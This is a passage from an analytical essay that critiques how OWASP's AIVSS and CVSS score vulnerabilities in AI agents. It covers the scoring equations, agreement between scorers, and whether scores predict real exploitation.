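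FIRST's specification for version 4.0 explains how FIRST built the table. FIRST sorted the roughly 15 million possible vectors, including those with threat and environmental information, into 270 groups. Experts compared vectors that represented the groups, and FIRST used the comparisons to rank the groups. Experts then chose where in that ranking each severity band should begin, and FIRST spread the groups in each band across that band's available scores.

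The Claude Code flaw scores 8.5, and the most severe flaws in its group score 8.7. One of those flaws gives the same control over a system to anyone with an ordinary account and a network connection. The Claude Code flaw requires local access or a user who opens something malicious, so interpolation lowers its score by 0.2.

The new method resolves part of Spring's objection. Nobody has to defend 0.62 any more, and the order of the groups comes from comparing them directly instead of adding up unlike things. But the distances between scores still don't measure anything. Two neighbouring groups may be 0.1 points apart only because that spacing fit within the band, and interpolation treats the steps between levels as equal. The ranking is also still based on expert opinion.

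The table covers only CVSS's own factors. OWASP would have needed a new set of groups and a new round of expert comparisons to include ten more factors in the same way. Instead, OWASP kept the table for the CVSS base score and added its own factors by arithmetic.

### The two AIVSS equations

OWASP has published two different equations. B is the CVSS 4.0 base score of a finding, F is the sum of the ten factors, T is a threat term that depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and M is a mitigation term.

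Version 0.5: score = (B + F) ÷ 2 × T

Version 0.8: score = (B + (10 − B) × F ÷ 10 × T) × M

The version 0.5 document has no mitigation term, but some users have added one. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of Google's payment protocol for shopping agents, multiplies the version 0.5 score by a mitigation factor, M, and sets M to 1 to leave mitigations out.

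Version 0.5 takes a plain average of the flaw and agent scores because OWASP considers the two equally important. Aviv and colleagues add that both scores run from 0 to 10. But a shared range doesn't make them comparable. Averaging room temperature and a hotel's star rating would be meaningless even if both were put on a scale from 0 to 10.

Version 0.8 starts from B and adds a fraction of the gap between B and 10, with F determining the fraction. This reflects OWASP's view that the agent amplifies an existing flaw.

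In version 0.8, T is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97. OWASP justifies this high default by noting that many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, so little work remains once someone has demonstrated one. M is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

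The two versions' factor lists also differ slightly. Version 0.8 replaces version 0.5's factor for goal-driven planning with one for natural language, and it changes some levels. For example, a chat product that remembers only the current conversation would score 0 for memory in version 0.5 but 0.5 for persistence in version 0.8. The next comparison uses the same sums for both equations to isolate the effect of the arithmetic.

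### One finding through four interfaces

One of OWASP's examples is a logging defect with a base score of 5.3. An ordinary user can trigger actions that the system fails to record properly. Suppose that the four interfaces share a logging system with this defect, and that T is 0.97 and M is 1.

For tool use, F is 4.5. Version 0.8 multiplies the distance from 5.3 to 10, which is 4.7, by 0.45 and 0.97 to get 2.05. Adding this to 5.3 gives 7.35, or 7.4 after rounding. Version 0.5 averages 5.3 and 4.5 to get 4.9, then multiplies by 0.97 to get 4.8. The table shows the results for all four interfaces, and for a much worse flaw with a base score of 9.4.

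| | Chat | Bare API | Tool use | Autonomous code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor sum F | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| B = 5.3, version 0.5 | 3.5 (Low) | 3.5 (Low) | 4.8 (Medium) | 6.7 (Medium) |
| B = 5.3, version 0.8 | 6.2 (Medium) | 6.2 (Medium) | 7.4 (High) | 9.2 (Critical) |
| B = 9.4, version 0.5 | 5.5 (Medium) | 5.5 (Medium) | 6.7 (Medium) | 8.7 (High) |
| B = 9.4, version 0.8 | 9.5 (Critical) | 9.5 (Critical) | 9.7 (Critical) | 9.9 (Critical) |

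Holding B fixed isolates the effect of the equations, but in practice B could also vary between interfaces because CVSS counts damage to subsequent systems. Both equations put the interfaces in the same order, but the logging defect in the unattended agent is Medium under one and Critical under the other.

Version 0.5 can also lower the score of a serious flaw just because the product around it is simple. A flaw with a base score of 9.4 drops to 5.5 in a chat product. In an OWASP example, a sabotaged software library takes over the host computer as soon as the agent starts. The base score is 9.3, but F is only 1.0, so the final score is 5.0. OWASP wrote that the low factor sum "correctly moderates the very high CVSS score". That reasoning is hard to accept, because an attacker who has taken over the computer doesn't need the agent to be autonomous. Version 0.8 scores the same scenario 9.7.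 OWASP also raised F to 6.5, but most of the increase comes from the new equation, which would have given 9.4 even with the old F.

Switching from version 0.5 to version 0.8 would change at least one published rating. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5 to score 48 threats to Google's payment protocol and rated eight of them High in at least one architecture. An attack that reuses a valid payment authorisation has a base score of 8.9, but they scored it 6.3 for a single agent and 6.7 for several agents that could reuse the authorisation at the same time. Both scores are Medium. With the same factor sums, version 0.8 would give 9.3 and 9.4, which are both Critical.

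Adding factor levels by hand can introduce errors. In seven of the ten worked examples for version 0.5, the listed levels don't add up to the stated total. The largest error is in the tool misuse example, where the levels add up to 7.0 but OWASP gives 8.5. Correcting the sum would lower the final score from 8.7 to 8.0. The sums in version 0.8 are all correct.

### Compression at the top of the scale

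Version 0.8 produces the smallest score differences between interfaces when the flaw is most serious. The difference between chat and autonomous code execution is 0.63 × (10 − B) with the usual values of T and M. This is 3.0 points for the logging defect and about 0.4 for the flaw with a base score of 9.4. The difference is always about 3.2 points under version 0.5.

Some compression of scores is reasonable if the purpose is to decide which flaws to fix, because a flaw that gives an attacker full control is urgent in any product. But it's a defect when comparing interfaces, because an assessor with a list of severe findings would see nearly the same score for a chat window as for an agent that runs code all night.

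The equation also compresses differences between findings within the same agent. With M at 1, it can be rearranged as a weighted average of B and 10:

score = (1 − w) × B + w × 10, where w = F × T ÷ 10

For the unattended agent, w is 0.82, so the score mostly reflects the agent, and the flaw itself accounts for only 18% of the weighting. Any finding with a base score of 4.1 or more becomes Critical. Even a hypothetical flaw that did no damage (B = 0) would score 8.2, which is High.

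OWASP's ten worked examples show the same pattern. Their CVSS base scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and include all four bands from Low to Critical. After the adjustment, they run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. The bands would give a team with all ten problems little help in deciding which to fix first. The examples deliberately describe powerful agents with no mitigations, so scores for real products might be more spread out.

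Version 1 of CVSS had a different problem. Reid and colleagues report that its scores clustered around a few values and that high scores were rare, partly because the formula used multiplication. Statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped rework the formula for version 2. Anyone designing a new equation could catch either problem early by scoring every combination of levels and plotting the results.

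In the example that rises from 2.1 to 7.1, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal over many conversations. When the increase is this large, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of patching the flaw, since patching alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". This advice makes sense for prompt injection, which rarely has a complete fix. It would be misleading for an ordinary software flaw, because a complete patch removes the finding, even though the equation would still return 6.3 with B at 0.

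The threat term (T) also has an odd effect. It matters more for agents than for chat because it applies only to the increase, whereas in version 0.5 it multiplied the whole score. If the logging defect were purely theoretical, the agent's score would fall from 9.2 to 7.3, while the chat product's would fall only from 6.2 to 5.8.

### The mitigation term

In version 0.8, M multiplies the whole score, including the CVSS base score. The highest possible score before mitigation is 10, so the highest with strong mitigation is 6.7. A flaw that a scorer rates as strongly mitigated therefore can't reach High, however severe the flaw or powerful the agent. With partial mitigation the limit is 8.3, which rules out Critical.

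For the logging defect, strong mitigation reduces the unattended agent's score from 9.2 to 6.1, slightly below the 6.2 for a chat product with no mitigation. That order might be right if the agent runs in a sandbox that works. But the choice of M, which has only three possible values, has outweighed all ten factors, and M is the obvious value for a developer who wants a lower rating to dispute. OWASP partly guards against this by setting M to 1 unless the assessor can demonstrate that the mitigations work, and by reserving 0.67 for mitigations that have been tested and hold under real operating conditions.

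OWASP chose 0.67 because it believes no mitigation can remove all of an agent's risk. It calls the number a "provisional anchor", reached by consensus, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their mitigations work. OWASP is more open about its choice than the CVSS 3.1 specification, which doesn't explain its constants. However, the bands depend heavily on the 0.67 figure. With a minimum of 0.70, a finding at 10 would remain High. With 0.80, the agent's logging defect would also be High, at 7.3.

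A fixed percentage also can't represent how much safeguards differ in effectiveness. The nightly backup cut the shop's average loss by 98%, while the approval step cut it by 50%. AIVSS allows safeguards to reduce the score by at most 33%, which doesn't correspond to any percentage reduction in the loss.

The approval step already lowers F and can count again under M. If the scorer treats it as partial mitigation, the assistant's score for the logging defect falls from 7.4 (High) to 6.1 (Medium). The rubric would need a rule that each safeguard counts only once.

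### OWASP's caution about ordinal scores

OWASP acknowledges that AIVSS scores are ordinal. It tells users not to average scores across findings, because the average would be meaningless, and to compare findings by band instead of by decimal. A 9.4 and a 9.7 are both Critical, so users should treat them as equally urgent.

This advice is sound for the final scores, but it applies equally to their inputs. The CVSS base score and the ten factor levels are all ordinal, but version 0.5 averages them explicitly, and version 0.8 does so in the rearranged form above.

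Relying on the bands doesn't remove the problem, because the equation determines which band a finding falls in. OWASP considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because it crosses from Medium to High, yet by the same rule 7.0 and 8.9 are equivalent. Suppose a chat application had a flaw like the one in Claude Code, with a base score of 8.5, that gave full control of the user's computer. Version 0.8 would score it 8.8, which is High, while the logging defect in the agent is Critical at 9.2. OWASP intends some reordering of this kind and wants users to follow the AIVSS ranking over the CVSS one. Whether this reordering is right depends on how much a point of F should count compared with a point of B, and the equation's weighting is only an assumption.

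Mell and colleagues' defence of CVSS could also work for AIVSS. If a panel of experts compared findings in pairs without seeing the scores, and AIVSS reproduced their ranking, its equation would be acceptable as a black box for ranking. This test would be especially useful for pairs like this one, which AIVSS and CVSS rank in opposite orders.

### Rating interfaces without the equation

A provider could skip the arithmetic and publish only the vector of factor levels, which would still determine most of the ranking of these four interfaces. Autonomous code execution is at least as high as each of the other three on every factor, and tool use is at least as high as chat on every factor. No choice of numbers or weights could reverse those results, provided that higher levels always count for more. The API is higher than chat and tool use on non-determinism but lower on persistence, so ranking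 it against them requires someone to judge which factor matters more.

The drawback is that nobody can sort a long list of vectors automatically, and many pairs will have no clear order. Busy readers may also make up their own totals. Version 0.5 compromised by requiring a short vector beside the score. For the logging defect in the agent, it would read `(CVSS:5.3/AARS:8.5)`, where AARS is OWASP's name for the factor sum. A reader could see at once that most of the score came from the agent. Version 0.8 is worse in this respect because it makes recording these components optional.

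Asking experts to compare the interfaces directly would also avoid the arithmetic. Four interfaces make only six pairs, so a panel could judge them all in an afternoon, once for misuse and once for accidents. Ranking every possible set of levels this way would be impractical, since ten factors with three levels each produce 59,049 combinations. The panel's ranking would not show how far apart the interfaces are in risk. It would also depend on the panel's knowledge, and experts disagree. In the CVSS experiment, the participant whose rankings differed most from the others' put a pair of flaws in the opposite order from a colleague 23% of the time on average. A panel comparing "chat" with "an agent" in the abstract might also repeat the common belief that agents are riskier, so its members would need the test results and the details of each product.

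Estimating probability and loss takes more work than the other methods, but it is the only one that produces quantities people can properly add and multiply. The shop can compare its average loss of $50 a run directly with the price of a backup or the value of the time the agent saves.

The numbers are hard to get. If the shop knew only that the probability of a $10,000 mistake was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, the average loss could be anywhere from $10 to $200 a run. The range would be even wider for deliberate attacks. An average can also hide a disastrous loss. A 1 in 200,000 chance of losing $10 million averages $50 a run too, but that loss would bankrupt the shop. An estimate should therefore include the range and the worst plausible loss.

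The choice among the three methods depends on the information available. Providers already know the factor levels of their own products and could publish them now. They could estimate the probabilities of common accidents from their logs, and customers could supply the costs. For rare attacks with no useful record, the evidence probably supports no more than a ranking by experts. OWASP is working on decision trees to use alongside its scores. A provider that still wants a single number should publish the levels with it and show how the ranking changes when the middle level is worth 0.2 or 0.8 instead of 0.5.

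## Testing whether different scorers agree

The factor totals for the four interfaces come from one set of judgements about ten factors. If a second scorer chose a different level for one factor, chat and the API might no longer tie. Publishing the levels instead of a total doesn't avoid the problem, because scorers may disagree about the levels.

The standard test is to have several people score the same cases with the same instructions, without seeing each other's answers until everyone has finished. Comparing scores that two organisations have already published for the same flaw is a weaker test, because the second scorer may have read the first score.

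### Correcting for chance

The simplest result is the percentage of cases on which two scorers agree. But two people who were guessing would also agree sometimes, and they would agree often if both gave the same answer most of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the scorers would agree if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them at random. κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

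Suppose two scorers sort 100 findings into Medium and High and agree on 90 of them. In the 10 disagreements, each scorer says High five times. The value of κ depends on how the other 90 are divided:

| Findings | Both say Medium | Both say High | Disagree | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Mostly Medium | 85 | 5 | 10 | 82% | 0.44 |
| Nearly all Medium | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

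In the second row, each scorer rates 90 findings Medium. By chance, both would choose Medium 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and High 1% of the time. In the last row, the scorers still agree on 90% of the findings, but they never agree that a finding is High, so their ratings don't help decide what to fix first.

Wide severity bands make scorers appear to agree more than they do. In CVSS, Medium runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so two scorers can be almost three points apart and still count as agreeing.

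Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends plain κ only when the same two scorers sort every case into unordered categories. For ordered levels, a weighted κ counts near misses as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha (α) also allows for more than two scorers and missing ratings. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for scores on a continuous scale.

There is no natural threshold for good enough agreement between scorers. On a popular scale, κ above 0.61 counts as "substantial", but the scale comes from behavioural science and, as Caban points out, has no special authority for AI. Caban proposes a minimum α of 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. Many studies of AI agents report nothing that can be compared with either figure. Of 55 papers Caban selected, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic.

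### The record of CVSS

Wunder and colleagues summarise two early tests that compared scorers with the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) instead of with each other. In Holm and Afridi's *An Expert-Based Investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2015), 384 people scored flaws under version 2, and 38% of their ratings differed in severity from the NVD's. Some of those differences could have come from errors in the NVD.

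*Measuring the Accuracy of Software Vulnerability Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) had 73 students and professionals score 30 flaws under version 3 of CVSS. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but scores from those two groups also varied widely. The study left out Scope, the factor for damage beyond the flawed component, because even the designers of CVSS disagreed about how to set it. The results therefore don't cover one of the factors most likely to cause disagreement.

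In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues had 196 people who used CVSS at work each score four flaws under version 3.1. They analyzed three factors that experienced users had called troublesome, including Scope. The table gives approximate percentages, along with the level that follows from FIRST's published examples.

| Factor | Flaw | Participants' answers | Level from FIRST's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
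| Attack vector | Chrome runs an attacker's code from a PDF | Network 70%, Local 30% | Network |
| Attack vector | Adobe Acrobat runs an attacker's code from a PDF | Local 60%, Network 40% | Local |
| User interaction | The victim must click a malicious link | Required 76% | Required |
| User interaction | The victim visits a page where the attacker has stored code | Required 58% | Required |
| Scope | The malicious link or the stored code | Unchanged 60%, Changed 40% | Changed |
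| Scope | The Chrome flaw, the Acrobat flaw or a database flaw | Unchanged 60%, Changed 40% | Unchanged |

Participants split on Scope in nearly the same proportions for all five flaws, whichever level was correct, so a participant's answer revealed almost nothing about the flaw.

FIRST has since removed Scope, but attack vector is still in version 4.0. FIRST treats the Chrome flaw as a network attack because the browser fetches the malicious PDF itself, and the Acrobat flaw as local because Acrobat opens a malicious PDF that another program has delivered. Scorers of AI agents will meet similar cases. If a customer types an instruction into a delivery note on the shop's website, the assistant may later read it from the shop's own database. One scorer could call that a network attack and another a local one.

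Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had originally scored, mixed with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% gave at least one of the two repeated flaws a different severity rating, and 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%) changed. Differences of opinion between people can't explain this, because each person's new ratings were compared with their own earlier ones. Unclear definitions and hasty scoring are more likely causes. The participants' median time for a CVSS assessment at work was five minutes.

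These figures probably overstate how much scorers disagree about an ordinary flaw. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose cases and factors that experts expected to cause trouble, and participants had only short descriptions, without the knowledge they would have had at work. The study left out the factors for damage and required privileges because they depend too much on how people install and use the software, but scorers may well disagree about those too.

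Participants' years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on their accuracy, but consulting the official documentation while scoring improved it. About 30% of participants had never read that documentation.

Even so, 80% of them considered CVSS useful, while 85% thought its scores were inconsistent. These opinions are compatible because a shared list of questions can help people discuss a flaw even if they answer some of the questions differently. One participant liked CVSS "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring.

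Published scores still conflict. Besides the dispute over curl, *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* reports a flaw that scored 8.8 in the NVD and 5.5 in another database, and *Narratives Mislead* (2026) reports one that scored 8.1 on the bug-reporting platform Huntr and 3.5 in the NVD. Individual cases like these don't show how common conflicts are. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the NVD's scores with those of the organisations that register flaws, and found little disagreement between the NVD and Oracle, which has published many scores.

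### The payments-protocol test

Aviv and colleagues got a much better result in the most direct test of an AI score, which checked their AIVSS ratings of threats to Google's payment protocol. They had scored each of the 48 threats separately for every deployment architecture in which it could occur. The five architectures range from one agent on each side of a sale to a marketplace or a set of tools that buyer and seller share.

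Mandate replay, the reuse of a signed payment authorisation, scores 6.3 with one agent and 6.7 with several. The score rises because the factor for coordination between agents goes from 0 to 1, while the other nine factors and the CVSS base score stay the same. A provider could score interfaces the same way, keeping the finding fixed and changing only the factor levels that differ between interfaces.

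One person had assigned all the original scores. To check them, Aviv and colleagues recruited eight other raters from universities and industry and gave them 25 of the threats. All eight rated the same five threats, and each half of the group also rated a different set of ten, for a total of 120 ratings. The raters only chose levels for the 11 CVSS factors and the ten agent factors. The researchers calculated the scores and bands from those levels, so raters' arithmetic mistakes could not affect the result. Of the 120 bands, 111 (92.5%) matched the original.

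The raters also agreed with each other. Two raters put the same threat in the same band 92.3% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.80 by Krippendorff's α and 0.98 by Gwet's AC2.

Calibration is unlikely to explain much of the raters' agreement, because they had only two practice examples. The rubric probably mattered more. It defined how to translate each attacker's goal into CVSS terms, so that an unauthorised payment, for instance, counts as damage to integrity. It limited the non-determinism factor to attacks in which a model's decision helps the attacker succeed, and the self-modification factor to agents that can change their own code, prompt, tools, model settings or policy while running. OWASP's own worked examples leave room for disagreement about how to score self-modification.

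The test also left out some of the hardest choices. The questionnaire specified the architecture for each threat, so raters did not have to decide which deployment they were scoring. Raters also scored every threat on the assumption that demonstration attacks existed and that nothing mitigated them, so they never had to judge whether a safeguard worked. That judgment can change an AIVSS score more than all ten agent factors together.

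Two raters can also choose different levels for many of an agent's factors and still produce the same band. Under version 0.5, moving one agent factor up a level adds only about 0.24 points, so a scorer who began in the middle of the Medium band would have to move seven of the ten factors up a level to reach High. Some threats in the sample were near the border with High, where one different level could be enough to change the band.

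The spread of cases explains the gap between the two chance-corrected figures. AC2 is less sensitive than κ to one band being much more common than the others, and the study weighted it so that ratings in neighbouring bands get most of the credit for a match. On a four-band scale, this kind of weighting counts Medium against High as 89% agreement. The α of 0.80 is the more conservative figure, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.98. If nearly all the ratings were in two neighbouring bands, an α of 0.80 and an agreement rate of 92% would imply that roughly three quarters were in one of them, so someone who always chose that band would match most of the ratings without reading the threats.

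The raters clearly did better than that. The study is good evidence that people with a detailed rubric can reproduce the severity band of a well-described threat. It is weaker evidence about rating interfaces, because the raters saw each threat only in the architecture where its band was highest. Nobody tested whether they would also have rated mandate replay as slightly worse with several agents than with one.

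### Agreement on factors and agreement on ratings

Scorers can also agree on most of the factors and still reach different overall ratings. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) rated released versions of AI agents on 40 capabilities, such as whether the agent's runs have a limit, then used fixed rules to turn those ratings into a level from 0 to 7. The scorers were panels of three language models, so the results measure how consistent these models were, and people might be more or less consistent.

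For each agent, panels read a dossier of code and documents selected from the agent's public repository. A second panel that read the same dossiers gave 27 of 30 agents the same level as the first panel had. When both the panel and the dossiers changed, the levels matched for only 11 of 22 agents (κ = 0.09), although α for the ratings of individual capabilities was 0.81.

Missing ratings explain this. The calculation of α left out any capability that one panel could not rate because the relevant file was not in its dossier. But a missing rating could still affect an agent's level, because an agent had to reach minimum ratings on certain safety capabilities to move up. More than half of the differences between the panels (116 of 219) involved a capability that only one of them could rate. Similarly, two assessors of the shop's agent might agree on every factor they could both score but still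 give it different overall ratings if only one of them had seen a list of what its login can do.

Some capabilities were much easier to judge than others. The models' agreement about shortfalls, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for whether the agent's code runs in isolation and 0.82 for whether something controls its consequential actions. Agreement was only 0.42 for whether the agent keeps untrusted text separate from its instructions, and 0.25 for whether it reports its failures. Sandboxes and approval steps therefore look like promising factors for an interface rating. Resistance to planted instructions is just as important, but rating it may require a test result instead of a scorer's reading of the code.

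The α for whether the agent can be run at all was only 0.50, even though 74 of the 80 ratings were identical. This low figure was mostly a product of the statistic, since a few differences are enough to lower α substantially when nearly every case has the same answer.

Human scorers had similar trouble with incomplete evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors used only a fixed list of files to score 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects, from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases, or 60%. Their mix of scores would produce 32% agreement by chance, so κ is (0.60 − 0.32) ÷ 0.68, or 0.41. With partial credit for near misses, κ rises to 0.58 or 0.73, depending on the weights.

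Eleven of the 12 disagreements were by a single level. In the twelfth, one assessor gave a project 0 for scanning its code for flaws and the other gave it 2. The assessors tended to disagree when a project's documents described a practice but no file showed that anything enforced it. Huang and colleagues think such small differences are unlikely to affect the final assessment much.

In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor recorded a control as missing and the other did not. Under the framework's rules, an attack gets the highest feasibility level if even one of the core defences against it is missing. A difference between scores of 0 and 1 can therefore matter more than a difference between 2 and 3. Anyone who uses minimum requirements in an interface rating should test whether scorers agree at those cut-offs in particular.

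### Disagreement about harm

Most of these studies covered how a system works or how an attacker gets in. Scorers may find it harder to agree on how badly a chatbot's reply could hurt someone. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists rated eight qualities on five-point scales, with a written description of every point. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going over the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

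For the severity of potential harm, the ICC was 0.19, well below the 0.40 that researchers commonly treat as the minimum, and α was about 0. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the ICC only to 0.41. Across all kinds of harm, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might encourage suicide or hallucinations.

Agreement on severity was low partly because the ratings varied little. One psychiatrist's severity ratings averaged 4.73 out of 5, and for every model the three psychiatrists' ratings were, on average, within about half a point of their shared mean. But the psychiatrists also had large, consistent differences. When rating whether a reply was clear about the limits of AI, one psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and another gave 163 of those same replies a 2.

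Interviews showed that the psychiatrists' scores differed because the stricter one gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them. The more lenient one was satisfied with replies that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that better measurement can't remove, and they recommend keeping the separate opinions instead of averaging them.

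A rubric could still produce agreement here by requiring the explicit reminder, which the psychiatrists could easily check for. But whoever wrote the rubric would then have settled the dispute in favour of one of them. The CVSS users who contradicted their own earlier answers are a different case, because a clearer definition would not have overruled anyone's considered opinion. When scorers disagree about values, publishing both ratings with the reasons is more honest than publishing the average.

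Scorers may disagree more about some interfaces than others. The harm from a chat reply often depends on the person reading it, whom the scorer doesn't know. When an agent deletes a customer table, the damage depends on facts the scorer can check, such as whether there is a backup. Severity ratings may therefore be less reliable for chat than for agents, which would also make comparisons between the two less reliable.

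Asking scorers to rate severity and likelihood separately may not work as intended either. The psychiatrists rated both, but the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.91. They seem to have based both ratings on one overall impression of the danger.

### Raising agreement

Scorers agree more easily about things they can observe, such as an approval setting. If a factor has to cover something harder to observe, such as resistance to planted instructions, its levels can refer to the result of a specified test.

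Each level also needs examples, especially of borderline cases. For the autonomy factor, one example could be an assistant that looks up orders by itself but asks before deleting them. The examples should be where scorers will see them. Wunder and colleagues found in their survey that 77% of participants used an online calculator when scoring, but only about a quarter used the official documentation, which is split between three documents. They suggest building fuller guidance into the calculator.

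All scorers should work from the same evidence file. For each interface, the file would include the system prompt, the list of tools, the permissions of each login, the approval settings and the test results. Low scores need particular care because they often depend on showing that something can't happen. In an example from *Narratives Mislead*, a bug report may not include whether an attacker on the network can reach a faulty library function.

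The file will sometimes have gaps. Huang and colleagues count a control as missing if they can't find evidence of it. This is cautious, but it makes a poorly documented product look dangerous. Naik and colleagues report a range of possible levels instead, which seems better for comparing interfaces because readers can see that the uncertainty comes from missing evidence.

Two people should then score each interface independently. Having a colleague review a finished score doesn't count as a second scoring, because the first score is likely to influence the colleague's. Where the two scorers differ, they can reread the evidence together and, if it is still unclear, choose the level that implies more risk. Huang and colleagues settled their disagreements this way. The published agreement figures should come from the scores before this discussion, since almost any two people can agree after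 talking it over.

A provider that tests its own rubric also has to choose the cases carefully. If half are plain chat windows and half are unattended agents, the differences will be so obvious that scorers agree on most levels, and κ will be high too because the cases are evenly spread. Scorers who can all tell a chat window from an agent may still disagree about which of two agents has the better safeguards, so the provider should include several products of each kind and report agreement for each factor within each interface.

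## Testing whether higher scores mean more harm

Even if every assessor gives the shop's unattended agent 8.5 and its chat window 2.0, their agreement doesn't show that the agent does more damage. To test that, an assessor could compare the scores with the judgement of experts who haven't seen them, with a model's behaviour in a controlled test, or with harm in actual use. CVSS scores have matched expert judgement better than actual harm. Mell and colleagues found that the CVSS formula closely reproduced the rankings of the committee that maintains it.

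### CVSS scores and exploitation

The easiest sign of harm to count for a software flaw is exploitation, meaning observed attacks on real targets. Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, tested CVSS with the method used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. They checked whether flaws that attackers had exploited (the cases) had higher scores than comparable flaws that attackers had not (the controls). They concluded that fixing a flaw because of its high CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random. Published attack code was a better guide, and the sale of an exploit on criminal markets was better still.

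Part of the difficulty is that attackers exploit so few flaws. According to the news site Clubic, public records for 2026 held more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, and the security company VulnCheck said attackers exploit about 1.4% of them. That would be about 1,400 flaws. Suppose a company had to deal with all 100,000 and fixed the half that scored 7.0 or more. The table shows how much of that work would be useful.

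| If the scores were | Exploited flaws fixed | Fixes spent on flaws nobody exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to exploitation | 700 of 1,400 | 49,300 (98.6%) |
| Fairly good at predicting it | 1,148 of 1,400 | 48,852 (97.7%) |
| Perfect, with every exploited flaw at 7.0 or more | 1,400 of 1,400 | 48,600 (97.2%) |

Even with perfect scores, more than 97% of the work would go to flaws that nobody attacks, because only 1,400 of the 50,000 flaws in the group would be under attack. A company that relied on the score alone would need a much higher cut-off, and it would then matter a great deal whether the highest-scoring flaws were the ones under attack.

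Sasha Romanosky, who worked on the creation of CVSS, told CyberScoop that they often weren't, and that this realisation led to the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). FIRST maintains both systems. EPSS uses data on past attacks to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST compared the two on about 139,000 flaws in October 2023, using version 3 of EPSS (version 4 followed in March 2025):

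| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of fixes that went to exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7.0 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

These figures show a stronger link between CVSS scores and exploitation than Allodi and Massacci found. They imply that attackers were about 3.4 times as likely to exploit a flaw scored 7.0 or more as one scored lower. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the earlier study used an older version of CVSS and matched its cases with similar controls. If popular software tends to get both higher scores and more attacks, that matching would remove some of the apparent link. Either way, CVSS is a weak predictor of which flaws attackers will exploit.

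EPSS still missed 37% of the exploited flaws at that threshold, and it depends on where people are watching for attacks. Pete Allor of Red Hat, who was on FIRST's board when it set up the EPSS group, told CyberScoop that EPSS was very good on Microsoft and Adobe products but had little visibility into routers and open-source software. The same gaps in detection affect any test of CVSS, because a flaw is counted as unexploited if nobody detects the attack.

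### Whether exploitation is a fair test

Defenders of CVSS reply that it was never meant to predict exploitation. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco told CyberScoop that most complaints come from people who misunderstand what CVSS was designed for and treat it as a complete solution. He had yet to see a programme succeed at prioritising flaws without using the base score. On this view, CVSS should be judged by whether high-scoring flaws do more damage once someone exploits them. Testing that would require loss figures for individual flaws, which companies seldom publish.

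The reply works for anyone who uses the base score as one input among several, but not for an auditor who orders a company to fix everything above 7.0. It also fits poorly with the design of CVSS, because the base factors for ease of attack would be hard to justify if they were unrelated to exploitation.

OWASP can less easily give the same answer for AIVSS, because it calls the agent's part of the score the "Agentic AI Risk Score" and includes the threat term in it. A provider that publishes an interface rating as a measure of risk would have the same difficulty.

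### AIVSS and expert judgement

In December 2025, OWASP surveyed contributors to the project about the relative severity of its ten core risks for AI agents. It also calculated an AIVSS score for one example of each risk. The table shows both sets of results and the order in which OWASP lists the risks. OWASP says this order runs from most to least severe, as assessed by experts.

| Risk | Contributors' survey | Place in OWASP's list | Score of the worked example |
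|---|---|---|---|
| Access control violation | Highest | 2 | 9.7 |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | Close behind | 7 | 9.2 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Close behind | 10 | 7.1 |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | Upper middle | 4 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | Upper middle | 1 | 9.9 |
| Memory and context manipulation | Upper middle | 6 | 8.9 |
| Supply chain and dependencies | Middle | 8 | 9.7 |
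| Identity impersonation | Middle | 5 | 9.3 |
| Untraceability | Lower | 9 | 8.3 |
| Cascading failures | Lower | 3 | 9.4 |

If the risks within each survey group count as tied, the correlation between the survey and the scores is about 0.03, which is practically none. Goal manipulation was near the top of the survey, but its example has the lowest score of the ten. Cascading failures were near the bottom, but their example is rated Critical and has the fifth-highest score.

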